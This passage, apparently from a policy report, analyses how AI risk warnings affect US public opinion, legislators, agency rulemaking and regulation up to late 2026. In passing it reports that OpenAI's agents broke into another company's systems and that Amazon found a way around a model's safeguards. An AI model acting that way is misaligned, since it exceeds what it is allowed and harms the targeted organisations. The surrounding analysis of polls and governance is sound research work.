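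These grants are evidence against the idea that funders abandoned work on present harms. The grants might still have been larger without the warnings, and some foundations may have given because they feared that extinction was getting too much attention. ChatGPT also raised interest in every kind of AI problem, so the effect of the warnings is hard to isolate.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that the distraction claim holds only if the warnings caused some change, such as more hype and investment, and that change drew attention away from present harms. They doubt both links. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the resulting speed of development then made people worry about existential risk. They add that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand. Comparing budgets, hearings and staff time for each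 kind of harm before and after the warnings would be a better test of the institutional claim.

### Fearful, hopeful and everyday messages

*Framing* means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, and it affects what people want done as well as how frightened they are. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about existential risk from AI raised people's sense of danger the most. A hopeful message increased support for regulation more, because it also persuaded people that regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Both messages, and a mixture of the two, produced more support for regulation than no message.

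Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about something other than catastrophic risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

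Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling. The average respondent saw each message about three times, which gives roughly 3,500 judgements per message.

Jobs came first among the themes and children second, with the three messages about children doing almost equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

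This ranking is compatible with the experiment on fear and hope. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with one another, while the other researchers compared messages with no message at all. A warning of extinction can therefore increase support for regulation and still be the weakest of the six messages. The ranking is also based on what people find compelling in a survey, which may differ from what gets them to attend a town meeting. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

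Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor result. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms for AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which dramatised nuclear war and moved public opinion. They explain its effect by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If this is right, warnings about AI might become more persuasive after a serious accident.

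They still want rules against catastrophe but hope to get them indirectly. A scandal over a chatbot and a child's suicide could lead a legislature to require safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They concede that legislators might stop at age limits. Voters who ask for safer chatbots have also not agreed to slow the whole industry, so campaigners who want both should tell voters that.

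### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Four polling organisations published five national polls in the weeks after the September warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Most also think the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China.

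A Reuters/Ipsos poll followed within days. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% of respondents thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 69% had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. Respondents considered developing AI safely and responsibly more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, by 73% to 23%.

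The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked adults what the government should prioritise. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and as many to protecting American workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about half gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

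The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covered a second, larger Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers.

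The pollsters asked about pace and survival in different ways:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Most would slow it; very few would stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or silent |
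| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September, adults nationwide | Which of four courses should companies take? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | As above | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
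| Reuters/Ipsos, in Reuters | 30 September–5 October, 3,526 registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |

In each of the four polls that asked about pace, a majority thought AI development was too fast or wanted it slowed or stopped. Support for stopping depends heavily on the wording. Few people would stop AI "completely", but nearly a third would stop the most powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, a condition that sounds temporary and reasonable.

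### Why the 62% hardly moved

When Reuters and Ipsos asked voters about AI getting out of control in August 2025, roughly the same share agreed as in the poll fourteen months later. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, a researcher resigned over the danger of extinction, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. Opinion was already similar in 2023, when 61% of Americans agreed in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The Center for AI Safety cited that figure the same year. The 2023 question was worded differently, so its result is not strictly comparable with the later ones.

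The simplest reading is that the warnings persuaded hardly anyone. Lack of attention can't be the reason, since 69% were following the news about a slowdown. But the question asks only whether AI *could* endanger humanity, so a voter who raised her estimate of the chance from 2% to 20% would have answered yes both times. The warnings may have made worried people more worried without adding to their number. They may also have convinced some voters while President Trump's talk of a hoax put off others. Each poll also has a margin of error of around two points, so a real change of two or three points could go unnoticed.

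Other attitudes did change over this period. The share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% to 57%. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported on a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

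All the growth in the Quinnipiac and Rutgers figures came before the September warnings. Quinnipiac's figure was 53% afterward, about the same as in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change that could be chance in a sample of 1,277. Americans had therefore turned against AI before its makers asked for a slowdown, and the change showed most clearly in questions about daily life. Jobs and schools were prominent in the March poll.

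None of these polls can isolate the effect of the warnings. That would take at least repeated interviews with the same people, including some who had not heard the warnings, and even then those who had heard them would differ in other ways from those who had not.

### Worry without deference

The concentration thesis would gain support if frightened people handed the problem to those who claim to understand it. The polls show little sign that they want to hand it to company leaders. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom had just warned the public about that risk. At least 47% of adults must belong to both groups (73 + 74 − 100), so at least 64% of those worried about survival distrust the leaders.

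This distrust dates back to at least July 2023, when 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

People have little confidence in politicians either. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could do a good job. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters thought his administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

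Even so, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in that poll supported stricter government regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

People can distrust politicians and still want regulation, and some distrust politicians because they have failed to regulate. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the government was going to let companies "do whatever they want". Others may want an agency to make the rules but dislike the parties that would create it.

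Americans trust independent experts much more than politicians or executives. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a Gallup poll, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Gallup's respondents were less hostile to industry than the figures on trust suggest. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules, but 53% thought companies should create a shared set, almost as many as the 54% who wanted the government to make the rules.

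The public defers to experts up to a point. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans would give science 57% of the focus in policy debates and the public's values 42%. People who can test a frontier model often come from the same laboratories and universities as those who build one. A rule requiring independent tests would therefore take authority from executives but give some to safety specialists, who also belong to the technical elite. That authority is mostly epistemic, meaning that specialists judge what is true, provided that somebody else decides what to do with the results. In Verasight's June survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of respondents supported federal power to block a risky system.

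These polls measure opinion across whole populations at one point in time. They show that worry about AI and distrust of company leaders are both common, but not whether hearing a warning makes a person more or less willing to defer. Researchers could test this by showing people a warning from an executive and then asking them who should set the rules.

### Agreeing with whatever sounds alarming

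A high figure in a poll may reflect how readily people agree with a worrying statement. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, but 74% also saw a threat in competition from foreign workers, 73% in large corporations and 60% in illegal immigration. The figure for AI is still high, but its 10-point lead over foreign competition is more informative than the 84% itself.

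Poll results also depend on how strong a claim respondents are asked about. In the poll reported by Axios, 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. In June 2026, only 27% thought it *likely* that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Campaigners and sceptics could therefore each honestly cite a figure that supports their view.

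Policies usually get less support when a survey question mentions a drawback. Demand Progress (2025), an American advocacy group, published a survey of 2,000 adults that included questions of both kinds. When no drawback was mentioned, 76% said that companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. When asked to choose between more oversight with slower progress and less oversight with faster progress, 54% chose more oversight, 23% chose faster progress and 23% were unsure. The second result is a better guide to how people might respond once opponents of a bill start talking about its drawbacks.

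### Sponsors, missing answers and question order

Demand Progress, like many other poll sponsors, has an interest in its results. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which commissioned the 2023 poll reported by Axios, favours a cautious approach to AI. In that poll, 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. Three years later, Reuters and Ipsos found 55% in favour of slowing down, even though opinion of AI had soured considerably. Differences in question wording and answer options probably account for much of the gap.

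Organisations on both sides of the AI debate sponsor polls. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in advanced AI development, sponsored *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. Ipsos (2026) questioned about 21,000 people in 21 countries on behalf of Google. Sponsorship doesn't make a poll wrong, but it is a reason to read the full questionnaire, including what respondents read before they answered.

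Leaving an answer out of a poll can make people appear to hold an opinion they don't have. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. AP-NORC recorded "neither" as an answer, and it was the most common response. The Fox result suggests that the public is divided along party lines, while the AP-NORC result suggests that it has not found a party to trust on AI.

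The order of questions can also affect answers. Someone who has just answered five questions about rogue AI will probably sound more anxious on the sixth, and Fox News warns its readers that wording and order can influence results. Pollsters can reduce the problem. In October 2025, AP-NORC (2025) showed half its sample the answer options in reverse order. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) goes further by first telling respondents that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable, and then what other experts think of these concerns. Its results come closer to a considered judgement, but they describe the views of people who have read a briefing, and most voters haven't read one.

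### A worry that few people vote on

Worry about AI looks weakest in its *salience*, or how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But in Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which began the day after Fox published that result, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

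In Jain's figures, 27% of all voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI as a top issue, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, about one in seventeen ranked AI as a top issue. Voters who believed AI would probably end humanity were therefore barely more likely than voters as a whole to treat it as a leading political issue.

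The poll came before the September warnings and the midterm campaign, and the public may have come to see AI as a higher priority since then. It had been a low priority for some time. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues, who report this result, note that when few people give an issue priority, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. The technical elite can therefore influence AI policy even when most people distrust that elite.

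Some people may rank AI low because they think neither they nor the government could do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He expected AI to keep evolving and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

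## How warnings and public attention reach lawmakers

Theusch's worry can affect the law only if it reaches a lawmaker. The head of a large AI company can ask for a meeting, but a message from a member of the public competes with many others. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, including emails, calls and requests for tours, while the number of staff shrinks.

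A warning about AI risk can lead to a rule through experts or through voters, and both routes depend on lawmakers' attention. Researchers who study agenda-setting can't observe that attention directly, so they measure signs of it, such as the links legislators click and the subjects they tweet about.

### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether state legislative offices in the United States respond better to an email full of expert information than to one that tells a story, as they would if technical knowledge gave experts privileged access to lawmakers. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 of these offices.

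Each office received one of six emails at random. Some told a story, some gave facts and a fact sheet, and some, as a control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics. The competition story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar.

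Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories increased it by 34%. They concluded that stories were as effective as expert information. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition.

These are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. For example, if 5 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 6.4 would have responded to the expert information and 6.7 to the stories. More than 93 in every 100 would not have responded, whichever email they received.

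In a later article about the experiment, Schiff and Schiff report that legislatures with more staff and resources responded much more. They point out that this is a problem for anyone trying to inform lawmakers, since the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. Legislators in states without AI laws were also more likely to respond, perhaps because they had more to learn.

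A click doesn't show how a legislator would vote, and an aide may have made it. The experiment took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many legislators had probably given AI little thought. An email about AI in 2026 would reach people who already have opinions and hear from lobbyists on both sides. None of the emails in the experiment warned of extinction.

The experiment varied the content of the emails, but the think tank sent them all, so even Williams's story came from an expert organisation. The result therefore shows that experts can use stories as well as facts. It doesn't establish that lawmakers would pay as much attention to an email from a warehouse worker or a wrongly arrested man.

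Lawmakers may respond differently when senders write about themselves. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes trials in which researchers emailed legislators about substance use. Legislators clicked on the fact sheet more often when senders described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. They opened the email and replied to it less often when senders told somebody else's story. The AI think tank also told other people's stories and still gained clicks, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. If it does, people whom AI has already harmed have an advantage over campaigners who speak for them. Campaigners who warn of extinction cannot describe it from experience, though Coxon could write from experience about the people building AI.

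### When the public leads Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether ordinary people influence the agenda without an organisation behind them. He compared what the public, Congress and the New York Times wrote about AI from 2017 to 2019, using 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, every tweet about AI by members of Congress, and every Times article that mentioned artificial intelligence.

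Schiff then used keyword lists to sort the messages into three frames: innovation (economic growth and productivity), ethics (such as bias, rights and safety) and competition (rivalry with China). A message could belong to more than one frame. He counted the messages in each frame every week and analysed the resulting time series with two kinds of model.

The first kind, a regression with ARIMA errors, estimates how many more AI tweets Congress sends in the same week that the public's tweets rise by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly count usually varies.

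| Frame | Congress's average tweets per week | Extra tweets when the public's rise | Change | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | +22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | +20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | +13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | +4% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. A rise in Times coverage was associated with 13% more tweets from Congress.

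The second kind of model, a vector autoregression, looks at the order of events. It predicts this week's tweets from those of the previous two weeks. For Congress, the equation has this form:

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

Here C, P and N are the numbers of messages from Congress, the public and the newspaper, and t is the week. The public "leads" Congress if its earlier tweets help predict Congress's later ones after the model accounts for Congress's own earlier tweets and the news. Schiff found that the public led Congress but not the reverse, and that the public's tweets explained about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's.

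Public attention can lead congressional attention without causing it. Suppose a company announces a new model on a Friday. Enthusiasts tweet about it that evening, and members of Congress tweet the following week, after their staff have drafted something. In the data, the public would lead Congress, even though both were reacting to the company and Congress would have tweeted anyway. Schiff warns against reading the results as causal. He thinks the one-sided pattern makes a hidden common cause less likely, but a common cause would produce the same pattern if Congress were slower to react.

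The public led Congress on only one of the three frames, innovation. Schiff suggests that members of Congress may listen selectively, or that the public may care more about AI's economic promise than about its ethical risks. But the estimated effects were 20% for innovation and 13% for ethics, and that gap could easily be chance because all of Congress sends fewer than seven AI tweets a week. The evidence that the public has no influence on the frame of competition with China is stronger, since that estimate is close to zero.

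Members of Congress discussed ethics in almost none of their AI tweets at the start of the three years and in about half by the end, while its share of the public's AI tweets grew only from 5–6% to 8%. Someone other than the people tweeting about AI probably drew Congress's attention to ethics, perhaps the academics and civil society groups who were writing a great deal about it at the time. In his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) concluded that the public had played no key role in shaping concrete policy solutions and that the American AI agenda remained "primarily expert-driven".

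People who add #AI to their tweets are also not representative of voters. Many of them probably work in technology or invest in it, which would help explain why they write about innovation nearly four times as often as ethics. If so, the industry may be partly responsible for what looks like the public leading Congress.

Evidence from outside AI is mixed on how far lawmakers follow the public. Schiff cites a study of 100 policy topics in which Barberá and colleagues found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. *Bottom Up?*, which analyses more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, finds that state legislators did respond to people in their own states and, to a moderate degree, to regional media. They also consistently took up subjects that members of Congress were debating. A national warning about AI could therefore reach a state legislature through Congress as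 well as through local voters.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Neither the emails nor the tweets cover the period when warnings of extinction became front-page news. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) come closer to covering it in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They put the same survey questions to 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and to 504 in May and June 2023.

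Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties to 16 points. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. The share who expected those effects to be positive overall fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% a year later, while the share who expected them to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

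The warnings may have contributed to this change. The open letter calling for a pause appeared in March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction while the second survey was under way. But ChatGPT had come out six months before that statement, and officials could try it. Hatz and colleagues connect the change mainly with ChatGPT's release, but acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

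The officials mostly expected familiar social problems to grow between 2025 and 2050, with 83% expecting more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. The policies they supported most were stricter data privacy rules (80%), opportunities for retraining (76%) and regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair (72%). Officials could choose only from the policies that the researchers listed, and might have proposed different ones themselves.

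Most officials wanted AI regulated, but 52% said they would not feel informed enough to make decisions about it, while 30% said they would. Officials who think AI needs rules but don't feel able to write them will look for help, and specialists and companies are the readiest to offer it. Public concern can therefore give experts more influence. State legislators already make decisions about AI, but local officials may not need help soon, since 57% thought they were unlikely to make such decisions in the next few years.

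### Whom state legislators listen to

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked state legislators whom they thought it most important to listen to on AI. They sent a survey to the legislators from the email experiment in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Only about 2% responded, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, although the sample resembled the full population in most respects the researchers checked.

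Legislators ranked seven groups, among them private companies, academics and think tanks, advocacy groups and members of the public. Republicans ranked companies much higher than Democrats did and were also more inclined to listen to the public, while Democrats preferred academics, the federal government and international bodies. On the social and ethical side of AI, both parties ranked academics second on average. Academics therefore have a good claim to be the experts whom both parties trust, at least on that subject, though companies have an advantage in reaching Republicans.

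About 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

Jacobson and colleagues also used committee records, testimony and votes to follow how legislators made laws in three states. In these states, attention did end in legislation, and different people directed that attention in each one.

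Idaho passed a law in 2019 on software that helps decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. Supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, which some legislators disputed. The Republican sponsor then stressed openness instead, and the legislature dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The final version, which gave the public access to documents about the software, passed unanimously. Jeff Clayton, who led a trade association for companies that insure bail, was one of the people most closely involved in drafting and amending the bill. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software might encourage.

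In 2019, Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties supported the bill, and no witnesses appeared at its House committee hearing. Two years later, legislators debated and passed an amendment that made some employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants. A small group of Republicans voted against it.

In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed the bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 the state passed a bill restricting face recognition in schools and policing. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour, only two witnesses opposed it, and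 some Republicans voted for it.

Jacobson and colleagues think academics can help the parties agree. The two Colorado bills are consistent with this, but they differed in other ways. Insurers were an established industry with many allies, whereas the face recognition company Clearview AI was only a few years old and had little lobbying experience. The face recognition bill might have won Republican votes even if no academics had been involved.

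The Idaho case is the best evidence that an outsider's story can influence a law. A representative of the ACLU told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The story interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill. It described something that had already gone wrong in their own state, an advantage that a warning about superintelligence lacks. Even so, the trade association probably had more influence over the bill's wording. It had no technical authority on AI and little popular support, but it had money at stake and knew how legislation works.

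### What agencies do with public comments

After legislators pass a law, an agency often has to turn it into detailed rules. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before making the rule final. They also ask for comments when gathering information. In principle, a truck driver has the same opportunity to comment as a chief executive.

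For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 public comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and analysed the evidence cited in 2,664 of them. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but in comments of equal length they cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

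These results are evidence against one form of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control by supplying most of the technical information. But companies may have little need for public comments, because they can lobby officials in private. Tran and colleagues also found that just 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as businesses, accounted for 55% of the cases in which commenters cited their own organisation's work.

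Most of the public is missing from this analysis. Tran and colleagues left out comments shorter than two pages, including 8,327 from individuals, about three in five of all the comments gathered. They also removed near-identical comments from organised campaigns, such as one in which animators told the government that AI companies had used their work without permission or payment. These choices make sense in a study of citations, but they also reflect how differently universities and individuals take part, since universities send research while most individuals send short statements of their opinions or experiences.

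Tran and colleagues could not test which kind of comment regulators use, partly because many of the requests for comment have not yet led to a rule. The earlier research they review, on regulation in general, gives conflicting answers. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. In a study of 854 rules, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love attributes to the agencies' need for a record that will stand up in court. In a survey of 115 former environmental regulators, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which would favour universities and companies over the animators.

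In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia used public comments on AI, and concluded that none of the three was truly responsive. A US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions about open-weight models, and 241 of the 326 replies came from individuals. Its final report did not explain how the comments had influenced it. Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on its AI plan, received 73 replies and published the final version six days after the deadline. The ministry said it had used the replies, but the document did not identify any resulting changes.

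Australia did better, allowing two months for submissions and receiving 510. It also held smaller meetings and a virtual town hall with 345 participants. Its published response linked concerns to particular measures, so Aaronson and Moreno's verdict seems a little harsh here. One of those measures was a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards, created in response to submissions that asked for specialised oversight.

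### From attention to law

Experts seem to have the greatest advantage once lawmakers are interested. Stories did as well as technical information at getting legislators to click, and an account of a local lawsuit helped win over sceptics in Idaho. But officials who feel uninformed need someone to tell them what a rule should contain, and both parties are willing to ask academics. The public can therefore get AI onto the agenda and still have little influence over what lawmakers do about it.

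This evidence fits the concentration thesis's claim that attention leads officials to consult experts. It gives less support to the idea that warnings of catastrophe are the cause. The academics in Colorado testified about how well face recognition works and whether it is biased, so critics who stress present harms can also be consulted as experts. The bail insurers got the outcome they wanted in Idaho without being AI experts.

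The step from attention to law is the least certain part of both chains, because none of these studies measures how much an increase in attention changes votes or the text of a bill. Jacobson and colleagues traced this step in individual cases, but only for bills that passed. A legislature may have paid just as much attention to many bills that failed.

Schiff and Schiff chose at random which email each legislator's office received. Researchers could use the same method to test something more substantial, such as a series of meetings with constituents or briefings by specialists, and then compare which bills the legislators sponsored and how they voted. They would need a large sample, because party loyalty decides many votes regardless of what a legislator has heard.

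Tracing how warnings reach lawmakers would also require recording what kind of law followed. The Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy* discusses research on state AI legislation which found that party alignment and institutional capacity affect whether a state adopts consumer protection or economic development policies. The same public alarm about AI could lead one state to protect consumers and another to subsidise the industry.

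## Who decides under the rules that concern has produced

Since 2023, governments have responded to concern about AI with an executive order, testing institutes, a European law, voluntary agreements and a growing number of American bills. Each determines, or would determine, who judges whether an AI system is safe enough to build or sell. A government can act on AI risk without giving any power to the people who warned about it.

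### The first wave

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in 2023 OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models, the European Union hurried to fit generative models into its draft AI Act, and governments met in Britain for a safety summit. Neither Britain nor the EU nor the United States adopted licensing.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Officials could read the results but gained no power to stop a release. Biden issued the order without Congress, relying partly on a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, so President Trump could revoke it on his own, and did so on his first day back in office.

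Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, brought technical experts into government to test models. Companies give the institute access by agreement. Its staff can offer expert judgments about a model's risks, but they cannot block its release.

The EU went further with its AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies still write their own safety plans, but public officials judge those plans under a law that an elected parliament passed, and companies can challenge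 the fines in court.

According to CSIS, the American government then began to worry about overregulation and opposed states that tried to regulate frontier AI, while international meetings turned from safety to investment and adoption. Hinton, Bengio and others kept warning throughout, so warnings alone were evidently not enough to keep governments interested.

### Secret reviews in Washington

In June 2026 American officials gained influence over which models companies could release, without any involvement from Congress. Trump's Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, to design a framework for reviewing models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. According to Crowell & Moring, the order seems to have been a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. MeriTalk's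 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

The review soon looked compulsory. The export controls that made Anthropic disable its newest models lasted nineteen days, and OpenAI spent two weeks offering GPT-5.6 only to approved organisations. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody published the criteria for choosing these organisations. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary. The action apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards, without a formal test or an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. The government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether officials acted from caution or hostility.

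Two think tanks from opposite sides of American politics reached much the same conclusion. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it an involuntary system of advance approval. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, had argued that courts would immediately block any permit system without a basis in statute. But a court can act only if someone sues, and De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

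Officials finished the framework in August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not released it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review models before release, as they have for decades with other technologies that have military uses, but she objects to the secrecy. Under export controls on encryption, the government published the key length that triggered a review and kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review of an AI model. Without published thresholds, companies depend on their relations with the White House.

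In this episode, officials used an export law for something it was not designed to do, which is the closest recent American AI policy has come to an exceptional power. It is good evidence that officials can take control of AI releases without a public debate. But it does little to support the claim that talk of extinction leads to emergency rule, because it happened three months before the September warnings and the immediate worry was hacking.

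### What the companies promised

In September Trump turned to what he called "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the six companies behind the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the administration. They are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by then.

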